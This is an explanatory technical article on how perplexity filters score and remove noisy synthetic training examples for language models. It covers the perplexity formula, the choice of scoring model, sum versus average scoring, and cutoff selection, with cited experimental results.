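# Perplexity-based filtering of noisy synthetic training examples: how it works and when it removes useful data

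## What perplexity measures and what makes a synthetic example noisy

Perplexity filtering is a way to clean training data for language models. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it, and can write by doing this repeatedly. Much of the text that developers now use to train language models was written by other language models. A synthetic example is a training example written by a model instead of a person, such as a question with its answer or a news sentence with the names marked. The model that writes the examples is called the generator, and some of its output is garbled, off topic or wrong. The filter passes each example to a scoring model, which may be the generator itself, and computes the example's perplexity, which is low when the scoring model could predict the text easily and high when it could not. The filter removes examples with bad scores,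 and developers train the target model on the rest.

Most methods for making synthetic data generate a large set and then filter it, and most of the output ends up discarded (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*). *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the chip maker NVIDIA that generated 300,000 candidate database queries and kept 96,500, using syntax checkers and language models as judges. Perplexity is attractive because it needs no reference answer or human label, only one pass of the scoring model over the text.

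### From token probabilities to a score

Language models process text as tokens, such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. To score an existing text, the filter uses the probability that the model assigns to each token in it, given the tokens before it, without generating any new text.

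Multiply these probabilities together and the result is the probability of the whole text. The product shrinks with every token and soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so in practice one adds the logarithms instead. Their sum is the log-likelihood. It is zero for a text that the model predicted with certainty and negative for every other text. Long texts have lower log-likelihoods than short ones merely because they are long, which is why the formula for perplexity (PPL) divides by the number of tokens, T:

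PPL = exp( −(1/T) × sum of log p(token given the tokens before it) )

Negating the average and taking the exponential gives a number of at least 1, which can be read as a count of choices. A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens at each step. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a language has only the words red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any sequence. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue".

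The scoring model might give the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Replacing the last token with a much rarer one could lower the final probability to 1/4096 and leave the others unchanged.

| Position | Probability, original text | Natural log | Probability, rare last token | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −0.693 | 1/2 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1.386 | 1/4 | −1.386 |
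| 3 | 1/2 | −0.693 | 1/2 | −0.693 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −2.773 | 1/4096 | −8.318 |
| Sum (log-likelihood) | | −5.545 | | −11.090 |
| Average per token | | −1.386 | | −2.773 |
| Perplexity | | 4 | | 16 |

One rare word quadrupled the perplexity of this four-token text, because the new token is 256 times less likely than the old one and the fourth root of 256 is 4. The same substitution would raise the perplexity of a 40-token text by about 15 percent, and that of a 400-token text by little more than 1 percent. A short example can therefore fail a filter because of a single surname or chemical term, while a serious fault in one part of a long example can barely affect its score.

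Many synthetic examples have two parts, and one may want to score only the second. Conditional perplexity is the perplexity of one part of an example given the rest. Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues (2026), in *TuneShift-KD*, use it on model-written responses when they build a synthetic dataset to carry specialised skills from one model to another. In their formula the model reads the prompt, but the average runs over the N tokens of the response alone:

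PPL(response given prompt) = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(response token given the prompt and the earlier response tokens) )

Suppose the first two tokens of the four-token text are a question and the last two are an answer. The conditional perplexity of the answer is then the square root of 2 × 16, about 5.7. With the rare last token, it is the square root of 2 × 4096, about 90.5. The substitution quadrupled the perplexity of the whole text, but it multiplies the perplexity of the answer by sixteen because the average no longer includes the easy question tokens.

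Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested each on the same 1.5 million words of other text. The perplexity was 962 for a model that ignored context, 170 for one that used the previous word, and 109 for one that used the previous two words. They add that two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. The measure comes from Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM and is usually used to compare models on a fixed text. A perplexity filter instead uses a fixed model to compare texts, and the formula doesn't guarantee that this ranks them by quality.

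### The kinds of noise

Havrilla and colleagues treat the quality of a dataset as relative to a task, so a good sonnet is noise in a set of tax questions. An example is noisy if it is garbled, off topic, or paired with a wrong answer or label.

Garbled and truncated text is the most visible kind of noise. *ErrEval* (2026), a system for judging model-written questions, lists errors that include questions that break off, misspellings, bad grammar, and "questions" that are really statements. The tags and extra text around an example can also be faulty. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of human and model-written data for the later stages of training, had to correct the tags that mark who is speaking, strip introductory remarks and the generator's comments on its own output, and drop responses of extreme length. The length filter alone cut the average helpfulness response from 227 tokens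 to 180.

Off-topic text can be well formed. In *ErrEval*, the category covers questions unrelated to the passage they were supposed to be based on. A milder case is an answer to a question that nobody meant to ask. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model whose developers tried search-engine answers as training text, gives the example of an answer that states how many eggs a hooded crow lays. The developers worry that the trained model may then give that number when someone asks how long the bird incubates its eggs.

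Another kind of noisy example is fluent text with a wrong answer or label, such as a tidy solution that ends in the wrong number or a sentence in which the generator has labeled a company as a person. A reader has to know or work out the right answer to see the error.

Near-duplicates are a problem with the dataset as a whole, since each copy may be flawless. *AliceAI* reports that answers about people's ages kept including dates of birth and death, although the question asked only for the age. A model that trains on enough of these may learn to include the dates in any answer, or to give a birth year in place of an age. A perplexity filter scores one example at a time and gives identical copies the same score, so near-duplicates are usually removed in a separate step that compares examples with each other. *Human or Synthetic?*, for example, removed generations that shared too many five-token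 sequences.

Training on noise can hurt because a model learns the patterns in its data, including mistakes. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used a large language model to label the names in a training set, then fine-tuned a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, on those labels. The large model also labeled the test set so that the two models' errors could be compared. Of the names the smaller model missed, 78.9 percent were at places the large model had also got wrong. The share was 81.1 percent for names with wrong boundaries, 63.4 percent for invented names and 55.1 percent for names of the wrong type. Some names are hard for any model, so the overlap probably overstates how many of its errors the smaller model learned from the large one. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if missing labels teach a model to miss names.

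Noise in the pretraining text also weakens a model's general language ability, though the damage depends on the amount of noise. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) reports results for small models trained on text with noise mixed in. The models were tested on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity here measures the trained model's performance, and lower is better. At the 160-million-parameter scale, it stayed at about 405 with 10 percent noise but rose to 489 with 30 percent and 797 with 50 percent. At the one-billion-parameter scale, even 5 percent noise raised it from 114 to 130, and 15 percent raised it to 160.

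A noisy training set can still be useful, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which training on Unnatural Instructions, a somewhat noisy collection of model-written tasks, gave results comparable to training on a carefully curated human set. Filtering removes examples, so it is worthwhile only if the improvement in the remaining data outweighs that loss.

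### The assumption behind the filter

A perplexity filter assumes that the scoring model will assign low probability to bad text. This assumption is sound for garbled text, because a scrambled sentence contains many word sequences that rarely occur in normal writing, and each one lowers the average log-probability.

Bad text can be predictable, though. Suppose a generator writes one wrong digit in a 200-token worked solution, and the scoring model gives that digit a probability of 1/1000 where the right digit would have had 1/2. If nothing else changes, the perplexity rises by about 3 percent, far less than it ordinarily varies between writers' styles. Text that repeats the same sentence twenty times may even have a very low perplexity under a modern scoring model, because after a few repetitions the next token is almost certain. Mistakes are even harder to detect when the scoring model resembles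 the generator, because the generator samples tokens to which it assigns high probability, and a similar model will tend to assign high probability to the same mistakes.

Good text can also have high perplexity, because technical vocabulary, dialect, rare proper names and unusual but correct reasoning all lower the probabilities the model assigns to the text. When the filter removes a correct and useful example, this is called a false rejection. The danger is that false rejections fall mostly on the rarest kinds of example in the set.

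Both the idea and its second weakness appear in *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), the pipeline that did much to spread the method. To get clean text in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, *CCNet* trained a 5-gram model, which predicts a token from the four before it, on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. After removing duplicate paragraphs and sorting the pages by language, it computed the perplexity of each paragraph and divided each language's text into three equal parts: a head with the lowest perplexities, a middle and a tail. It set the boundaries separately for each language because the distributions of scores differed, probably because the amount of Wikipedia training text varied. The English model was trained on 534 megabytes and the Gujarati model on 12.

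Wenzek and colleagues tested the split by training word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, on each third and scoring them on analogy questions. The English embeddings scored 77.9 from the head, 74.2 from the middle and 62.0 from the tail, and the Polish ones scored 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9. So on average, the perplexity score separated better text from worse. But the filter measured similarity to Wikipedia, and analogy questions test encyclopaedic facts such as the capitals of countries, so the test favoured the filter. The researchers also found valid text in the tail, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. They therefore deleted nothing by score and left that choice to users of the data.

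CCNet filtered web pages, most of them written by people. Perplexity filtering has since become a usual part of curating synthetic data as well. Van Duijn and colleagues list it among the typical steps, along with semantic deduplication, format checks, and scoring by a judge model, and say its purpose is to remove incoherent or off-distribution text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) combines it with deduplication and readability checks to filter social-media comments generated by several language models, using thresholds from earlier work.

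### The filter as a procedure

1. Score every example. Run the scoring model over the text and store the log-probability of each token, with a note of which tokens belong to the question and which to the answer. Either the full or the conditional perplexity is then available without a second pass.

2. Rank the examples from lowest to highest perplexity. Where a set mixes groups whose scores differ for reasons other than quality, rank within each group, as Wenzek and colleagues did with languages.

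3. Cut the ranking at a chosen perplexity, percentile or rank, which is the cutoff, and set the rejected examples aside without deleting them. CCNet's thirds are one way to divide the ranking, and some filters reject both ends.

4. Audit both piles. Greco and colleagues warn that filtering can remove difficult, rare or dialect-specific cases and leave a balanced set skewed, and they advise checking the rejected records along with the accepted ones. Read a random sample of each and count the false rejections in one and the noisy examples in the other.

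5. Train the target model on the kept examples and test it on real examples of the task that played no part in the training. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the most direct measure of whether synthetic data is useful, and also the most expensive, since it gives no signal until a full training run has ended.

6. Compare the result with random removal. Train a second copy of the target model on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered set, matching the total number of tokens as well, because a perplexity cut can change the average length. A comparison with the full set alone would mix the benefit of losing bad examples with the cost of having fewer. Repeat both runs with several random seeds. If the filtered copies do not beat the random ones by more than the seeds differ among themselves, there is no evidence that the ranking helped.

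## Choosing the scoring model and the text to score

A perplexity filter can score text with the generator, the target model, a separate neural model, or an n-gram model like the one in CCNet. These models need very different amounts of compute, and a low score means something different under each.

### The generator

The generator assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a pipeline that saves these probabilities can score examples without running a model again. Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020) filtered examples this way in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*. They fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, to read a passage and write a question along with an answer that appears in the passage. They generated ten question-answer pairs per passage and kept the five with the highest likelihoods. Earlier pipelines ran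 a second large model over the whole set to check the answers.

Shakeri and colleagues sampled each question token from the 20 most probable candidates, and within those only from the top 95 percent of the probability. Restricting the candidates this way scales up the probabilities of those that remain, so the probabilities saved for filtering should be the model's original ones.

The bigger problem is that a generator tends to give high probability to its own mistakes. In the most accurate version of the system, the generator wrote answers by always taking the most probable next token. From a passage about the population of the United States, it produced the question "What two cities have the highest populations in America?" and answered "California and Texas". That answer had a log-likelihood of −0.181, or a probability of 83 percent. A correct answer about the same passage, to a question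 on how much of the population is urbanized, had a probability of 87 percent. The only error that stood out was "third", given as the answer to which country is the most populous, with a probability of 16 percent.

Both wrong answers still ranked below the eight others from that passage, so a filter that keeps the best five would have removed them. A single cutoff for all passages would have a much smaller margin between right and wrong answers. Shakeri and colleagues call the score noisy. They found that a cutoff strict enough to leave only pairs whose answers a separate question-answering model reproduced exactly would discard the vast majority of the set.

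### The target model

A score from the target model measures how hard an example is for the model that will train on it. Fine-tuning usually minimises the average negative log-probability of the response tokens given the prompt, so a response's conditional perplexity under the target model before fine-tuning is the exponential of its initial training loss.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) uses this score to choose, from several responses to the same instruction, the one that is most probable under the target model. This takes one forward pass per response and no gradients. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) gives a reason this might help with long solutions. If the generator reasons in a different style from the target model, small differences add up over a long solution. When the target model later solves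 problems alone, it reaches partial solutions unlike any it saw in training.

There is good evidence for selecting the examples most predictable to the target model when one generator wrote all the candidates. In *The Signal is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) split worked solutions that all ended in the right answer into thirds by their average log-probability under the target model. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as generator, training on the most predictable third gave an average accuracy of 36.8 percent on maths benchmarks, compared with 33.8 percent for the middle third and 29.2 percent for the least predictable. The model scored 35.3 percent before this training, so training on either of the less predictable thirds made it worse.

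Because the score depends on the target model, each new target model seems to require a new filtered set. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) built separate sets in *SynthCoder*, where they fine-tuned two code models, Seed-Coder-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to restore a hidden span of code from the code around it. The examples were human-written code with spans removed, so the filter was cleaning a large corpus of varying difficulty, not correcting a generator's output. The base model of each family scored the candidates, and the filter rejected the 5 percent with the lowest perplexity and the 5 percent with the highest. The researchers reasoned that the base model had already mastered the most predictable examples and that the least predictable ones contained more errors. This produced a separate corpus of one million examples for each family.

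Yu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on the corpus that the Seed model had filtered, which shows how much Qwen gained from a corpus rebuilt with its own filter. On the aiXcoder benchmark, 55.9 percent of completions matched the original code exactly with either corpus. On CrossCodeEval, where completions depend on other files in the project, the figures were 51.2 percent with Qwen's own filter and 50.3 percent with Seed's. The gain was small, but each filter removed only a tenth of a common pool, so the two corpora must have overlapped heavily and a large difference was unlikely. All the trained variants in the ablation used some perplexity filter, so the study does not show whether filtering itself helped.

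### A separate neural model

Scoring with a small separate model takes less compute per example, and the scores can be reused for any number of target models. Guan and colleagues cite two precedents. *Perplexed by Perplexity* trained a small model to pick pretraining data for a larger one, and Superfiltering used a small model to find responses that remain hard to predict even given the prompt.

The loss from using a small scoring model can be modest. *When Less is More* (2023) pruned web text for pretraining with scoring models that ranged from 124 million to 52 billion parameters. The trained model's perplexity was 2.2 percent better with the largest scoring model than with the smallest. A scoring model trained on Wikipedia also produced better pruned sets than one trained on the noisier Common Crawl. However, web pages contain many gross faults that a small model can detect. The errors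 in synthetic data are more often wrong answers in fluent prose, and a small model may not know enough to give the right answer a higher probability. A larger scoring model is therefore probably more valuable for synthetic data than it was for web text.

A separate scoring model can also be stronger than the target model. Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shorten worked solutions by deleting or merging the steps that matter least to the perplexity of the whole. They trained two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, on the shortened solutions. Both reached higher accuracy when the steps were selected using perplexity from the newer Llama 3 8B than when they were selected using the trained model's own perplexity. The researchers suspect that a weak model's perplexity also reflects its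 trouble with mathematical notation and the flow of the language, which makes it a less clear measure of the reasoning. Their experiments removed steps, not whole examples, so the finding is only suggestive for filtering.

Sometimes a separate model is the only option. Cui and colleagues could not compute perplexity with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offers only as a service, so they used Llama 3.1 70B instead.

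### An n-gram model

An n-gram model doesn't need a graphics processor. In *Rethinking KenLM*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024) ran one over 211 million web documents in 37 minutes for $1.42, on a rented machine with 128 processor cores. They used KenLM, the standard software for this kind of filtering.

In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) had several language models write, or translate from English, about 560 billion tokens of pretraining text in ten Indian languages. They filtered the text with a KenLM 5-gram model trained on 14.5 million samples from Wikipedia, web collections and earlier synthetic text. The default cutoff for each language was the 80th percentile of scores on held-out text, so a fifth of that text would have failed. The whole pipeline, which also checked for the wrong language, repetition and low quality, discarded between 1.5 and 4.8 percent of each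 type of synthetic text. If the default cutoffs applied, the synthetic text passed the perplexity test far more often than the held-out text did. The paper describes the test as a check on fluency, and text from current generators is usually fluent.

A 5-gram model uses only the previous four tokens as context, so it cannot detect that the end of a paragraph contradicts the beginning, or that an answer is false. It is also not much use for conditional perplexity, because the question stops affecting the probabilities at the fifth token of the answer.

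Even in plain web text, a perplexity filter can keep poor pages because of their surface style. Kim and colleagues found that an n-gram model trained on scientific papers and textbooks let through advertisements for online roulette, since advertisers tend to write politely. The choice of training text still makes a large difference. The researchers took the pages rated as educational by a classifier that needs much more compute, and counted how many fell in the 30 percent of pages with the lowest perplexity. The share was 55 percent with a model trained on Wikipedia and 71 percent with the model trained on papers and textbooks.

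For question-and-answer data, an n-gram model is best used as a fast first pass to remove garbled text. Ranking the remaining examples more finely requires a neural model, preferably one that does not share the generator's training.

### Whole text, response or answer

Scoring the whole text suits pretraining documents, which have no prompt, and target models that will learn from every token. For this kind of training, *PPL-Factory* (Zhang and Gross, 2026) joins the documents and cuts them into blocks of 2,048 tokens, so that every score is an average over the same number of predictions.

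When an example has a prompt and a response, scoring the whole text combines the perplexity of both. An unusual but sensible question raises the score even if the answer is perfect. A long instruction shared by every example lowers the score and shrinks the differences between responses, because it adds the same easily predicted tokens to each average. Scoring only the response, given the prompt, removes both effects.

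The narrowest choice is the final answer alone. Shakeri and colleagues score each question-answer pair by

score = sum of log p(answer token given the passage, the question and the earlier answer tokens)

They left out the question because questions are usually longer than answers, so the question's log-probabilities would have dominated the total. Scoring only the answer also resembles the task of the model they wanted to train, which is to produce an answer from a passage and a question.

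This works only if the generator writes the question first. Shakeri and colleagues also tried a generator that wrote the answer first. Its answer probabilities could not depend on the question, so the researchers had to add the log-probabilities of the question tokens to the score.

An answer-only score can miss errors in the question. From a news report about contaminated melons, one version of the system generated "Who did the CDC have in custody over the tainted cantaloupes?", with the grower's name as the answer. The CDC, the US public health agency, had nobody in custody. But the grower is the most plausible answer to that question, so an answer-only score is unlikely to be low. A filter that uses this score needs a separate check on the questions.

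### Sum or average

The sum in this formula is the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. Dividing it by the number of answer tokens gives the average, which ranks answers as conditional perplexity does. The sum and the average can rank answers differently when the answers differ in length. Suppose a model has to choose between a two-token answer and a ten-token answer. The first two tokens of the longer answer are hard to predict, but the rest copy a phrase from the passage and are almost certain.

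| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4, then 0.95 eight times |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Sum of logs | −0.71 | −2.24 |
| Average of logs | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Conditional perplexity | 1.43 | 1.25 |

The short answer scores better on the sum, but the long one scores better on the average because its eight easy tokens offset the uncertainty of its first two. Shakeri and colleagues chose the sum because it worked slightly better. They suggest this is probably because averaging encourages longer pairs, which are more often wrong.

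In their comparison, the sum had a larger advantage for the generator whose scored text was longer. They trained question-answering models on the filtered sets, with and without added human-written examples, and tested them on four kinds of text. For the generator that wrote the answer first, whose score covers both the question and the answer, the sum gave more exact matches in all eight comparisons, by up to 4.4 points. For the generator that wrote the question first, whose score covers only the answer, the sum gave more exact matches in five of the eight.

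Summing log-probabilities brings back the length penalty that the division in the perplexity formula removes. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 at each token has a sum of −1.05, so it ranks below a one-token guess with a probability of 0.4, which has a sum of −0.92. This bias is tolerable for answers of a few words, especially when the filter compares answers drawn from the same passage. For worked solutions of several hundred tokens, the sum would mostly rank examples by length, so the average is the better choice, and it is safest to rank examples against others of similar length.

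### The first token

Averaging does not completely remove the effect of length, because the first token of a text is often much harder to predict than the rest. The model has little or no context for it, and many openings are possible. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.001 and every later token has a probability of 0.5. A 10-token text then has a perplexity of 3.72 and a 200-token text has a perplexity of 2.06, although the model predicted both equally well after the first token.

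Cui and colleagues corrected for this by starting the calculation at the second token, which makes both perplexities in the example exactly 2. They did this because their method compares longer and shorter versions of the same solution, and an outlier at the start would have unfairly made the shorter versions look worse.

Skipping the first token suits long responses. In a short answer, that token may be the one that matters, since it can determine whether the answer is "third" or the name of a country. If the answer is one token long, skipping that token leaves nothing to score.

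### Weighting reasoning and final answer

A wrong final answer barely changes the average over a whole worked solution, as in the earlier example of the wrong digit. It has a much larger effect when the answer is scored alone. If the probability of each answer token falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the answer's perplexity rises from 1.1 to 10.

Zhang and Gross therefore score the two parts separately. The target model computes the average negative log-probability of the reasoning tokens given the question, and then that of the answer tokens given the question and the reasoning. Each score is converted to a z-score: subtract the mean over the dataset and divide by the standard deviation. Without this step, the part whose scores varied more would dominate. The combined score is

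combined score = 1 × z(reasoning) + 0.5 × z(answer)

The answer gets the smaller weight so that a few tokens do not decide too much.

The score was tested by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on part of GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved after training on 30, 20 or 10 percent of the examples. The rule for choosing these examples from the ranking varies with the amount of data.

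| Part scored | 30% of the data | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 36.62 | 36.16 | 35.94 |
| Whole response | 36.47 | 36.39 | 35.25 |
| Reasoning only | 38.97 | 35.48 | 36.01 |
| Final answer only | 38.67 | 34.34 | 34.72 |
| Reasoning and answer, weighted | 39.42 | 36.92 | 36.32 |

At 30 percent of the data, scoring the whole response did no better than random selection, while every score that separated the parts gained at least two points. Training on all the data gave 39.88 percent. The combined score beat reasoning alone by 0.45 points, about six problems out of some 1,300, which could easily be chance. The results were less clear at 20 percent, where reasoning alone and the answer alone both fell below random selection and the combined score beat it by less than a point. People wrote the GSM8K solutions, so the experiment shows which score picks useful examples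 from a clean set but provides little evidence about which one detects a generator's wrong answers.

Longer solutions raise another difficulty when they come from several generators, because the most probable ones may not be the best to train on. Just and colleagues collected correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, many of them over 12,000 tokens long. The target model assigned the highest average log-probability to the solutions by Qwen3-32B, but training on them led to the lowest accuracy, while training on those by QwQ-32B led to the highest. A target model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.2 percent accuracy when trained on the most probable solution to each problem from the mixed pool, compared with 65.1 percent when the solutions were picked at random.

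Their alternative splits each solution into reasoning steps. It computes the average log-probability of each step given only the question and a few preceding steps, then averages over the steps so that long steps count no more than short ones. This score ranked QwQ-32B as the best generator, and selecting solutions by it raised the accuracy of the same target model to 72.6 percent. When the context included half or more of the preceding steps, the score again ranked the generators in the wrong order.

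The researchers' explanation is that a model learns individual steps and recombines them. They searched the training set for the text most similar to each test solution, and the average similarity was 0.935 out of 1 for single steps and 0.760 for whole solutions. Scoring by steps takes a forward pass for each step and requires another language model to mark where the steps begin. If the aim is only to choose a generator, 200 prompts were enough to reproduce the full dataset's ranking of generators.

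## Setting the cutoff

Once the examples are ranked by perplexity, the cutoff determines which ones the target model trains on. The same ranking can produce a better training set than random removal at one cutoff and a worse one at another.

### Kinds of cutoff

An absolute cutoff rejects every example whose perplexity is above a fixed number, such as 50. It doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset, so a pipeline can apply it to each example as soon as the generator has written it. It removes almost nothing from a clean batch but may remove most of a batch from a broken prompt. An absolute cutoff suits a pipeline that runs for a long time with the same scoring model on the same kind of text.

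A percentile cutoff rejects a fixed share of examples, such as the 10 percent with the highest perplexity. It doesn't require knowing what a normal score is, and it sets the size of the kept set in advance, which helps when the training budget is fixed. But it rejects the same share no matter how many examples are bad. Suppose 2 percent of one batch and 25 percent of another are garbled, and the filter ranks all the garbled text worst. A 10 percent cut then rejects four good examples for every garbled one in the first batch. In the second batch, one in six of the kept examples is still garbled.

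Percentile and absolute cutoffs can be combined by using a percentile of clean text's scores as an absolute cutoff for other text. Manoj and colleagues used the 80th percentile, following the cleaning pipeline of *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), a collection of training data for Indian languages. After inspecting texts by hand, they raised the cutoff for languages where the filter was flagging good text. The filter flagged 15.1 percent of the synthetic Tamil text but only 0.2 percent of the Gujarati. A percentile cutoff computed on each language's synthetic text would have removed the same share of both.

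The earlier advice to rank within each group applies to kinds of example as well as to languages. *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) tested this on model-written reasoning about biology. The score combined perplexity with agreement among several generated answers, and a lower score meant more certainty. Keeping the lowest 10 percent within each answer class consistently gave better reasoning than keeping the lowest 10 percent overall. Scores were not comparable between classes, so the overall cut left too few examples of the rarer classes.

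A pipeline that generates several examples per prompt can instead keep the best-scoring few from each prompt, as Shakeri and colleagues did with five of every ten question-answer pairs. A passage about an obscure chemical raises the perplexity of every question written about it, but this does no harm when those questions are ranked only against each other. The method also preserves coverage by keeping examples from every prompt. However, it keeps five bad examples from a passage that the generator misread and discards five good ones from an easy passage. A loose absolute cutoff on the remaining examples can remove the worst of the bad ones. The method suits cases where generating extra text takes little compute, since it discards half or more of the examples.

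A two-sided cut rejects both ends of the ranking, usually by percentile. *GR-SAP* (2026), for example, discards synthetic queries below the 5th percentile and above the 95th, and Yu and colleagues removed the same shares from their code data. This makes sense when the low end contains repetition loops, boilerplate or tasks that the target model can already do. In a set of short factual answers, though, the most predictable examples may be the most reliable. Reading fifty examples from the low end takes a few minutes and is enough to tell which case applies.

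### Why an absolute value does not carry over

Perplexity has no fixed scale. *Glot500* (2023), a project that built a language model for about 500 languages, compared the perplexity of text in each language under three models. German and English were common in the training data of all three, but Papantla Totonac, a language of Mexico, was not.

| Language of the text | XLM-R Base | XLM-R Large | Glot500-m |
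|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.4 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 5.7 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Papantla Totonac | 589.2 | 89.6 | 23.5 |

With a cutoff of 50, typical German text passes under all three models, while typical Totonac text passes under only one. No single conversion factor would fix this, because going from XLM-R Large to Glot500-m nearly triples the perplexity of German and divides that of Totonac by almost four. These models predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so their perplexities are not comparable with those of a model that predicts the next token. But differences in training data, which cause the shift here, also affect next-token models.

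The kind of text matters as much as the model. Manoj and colleagues used the same type of 5-gram model and the same rule for every language, with roughly a million training samples in each. The cutoffs they ended up with were:

| Language | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Punjabi | 520 |
| Hindi | 640 |
| Marathi | 5,400 |
| Bengali | 5,800 |
| Gujarati | 7,740 |
| Telugu | 23,100 |
| Kannada | 29,400 |
| Tamil | 35,100 |
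| Malayalam | 84,400 |

The Hindi cutoff would have rejected nearly all the Malayalam text, while almost any Hindi would have passed the Malayalam one. The four highest cutoffs belong to the four Dravidian languages in the list. These languages build long words out of many parts, so each word is rarer, which is probably why an n-gram model predicts them poorly. Perplexity can vary in a similar way between code, legal prose and chat within a single language.

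Scaling the cutoff by each group's typical score is not enough, because groups also differ in how widely their scores spread. *IndicLLMSuite* reports perplexities for two collections of web text under an n-gram model trained on verified text. Scores for Hindi, Malayalam and Marathi were tightly bunched, while those for some languages with less data were widely spread. A cutoff such as twice the median could therefore reject almost no text in one language and a large part of the text in another.

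The perplexity formula also varies. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) raises 2 to the average negative log-probability, where the formula given earlier raises e. The two give the same result if its logarithms are in base 2, but if they are natural logarithms, a perplexity of 100 becomes about 24. Changing the base doesn't change how examples rank, so a percentile cutoff still removes the same ones. Other changes, such as skipping the first token, scoring only the response, or using a new scoring model, can change the ranking as well as the numbers, so even a percentile cutoff should then be set again.

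### Which part of the range to keep

Several experiments on pretraining text found that keeping the low-perplexity examples, the intuitive way to filter out noise, was the worst choice. Very predictable text may be repetitive or teach the model little, so the most useful examples may have higher perplexity.

In *When Less is More* (2023), Marion, Wang and colleagues ranked 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl web text by perplexity. They kept 70, 50, 30 or 10 percent of the data from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on each selection for the same number of steps. They then measured each model's perplexity on held-out text from the same source.

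Training on text from the middle of the perplexity range worked best. With a 52-billion-parameter scoring model, training on the middle 50 percent of the text improved the trained model's perplexity by 0.97 percent over the full set, and the middle 30 percent improved it by 0.80 percent. Both did better than the middle 70 percent, and the middle selections beat random removal at every size. The lowest-perplexity text produced the worst models, which got worse as the scoring model got larger. The advantage over random removal also held for a target model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the best selection improved perplexity by 1.5 percent. The gains are small, but they show that one can discard half or more of a web dataset without worsening the trained model's perplexity.

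Ankner and colleagues found that the best part of the perplexity range to keep depends on the dataset. They trained a 125-million-parameter scoring model on a random part of each dataset, scored the rest, and trained a one-billion-parameter target model on the half with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. They used the Pile, which combines 22 sources and takes 15.6 percent of its text from general web pages, and Dolma, which takes 81.3 percent from Common Crawl. The table shows average accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

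| Half of the data kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle perplexity | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Both datasets held more text than the target model needed, so the unfiltered model trained on a random sample with as many tokens as the filtered ones. The first row is therefore also a comparison with random removal. The middle half was best on Dolma but slightly worse than no filter on the Pile.

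Which part of the text the researchers kept affected the score more than how much they kept. With the best part of the Pile, the score was 15.74 when they kept 25 percent of the text, 15.62 at 50 percent and 14.28 at 75 percent. On Dolma, the scores for the same percentages were 14.85, 15.35 and 14.82. All of these beat the unfiltered model. Changing the amount moved the score by at most 1.5 points, while changing which of the three parts of the Pile they kept moved it by 6.

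The difference between the datasets probably comes from their mix of sources. The scores in Dolma formed a single symmetric peak, so keeping the middle half selected ordinary web text and left out the extremes. The scores in the Pile formed several peaks, as one would expect if each kind of source had its own typical perplexity. Filtering such a dataset by perplexity also changes its mix of sources. When the filter kept the highest half, the shares of two collections of web text nearly doubled, while those of arXiv papers, PubMed Central articles and GitHub code fell to a third or less of what they had been.

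That shift may have suited the tests, many of which cover general knowledge. With a three-billion-parameter target model, filtering the Pile raised the average score from 18.63 to 20.67 but lowered the score on arithmetic, logic and similar problems from 4.88 to 2.91.

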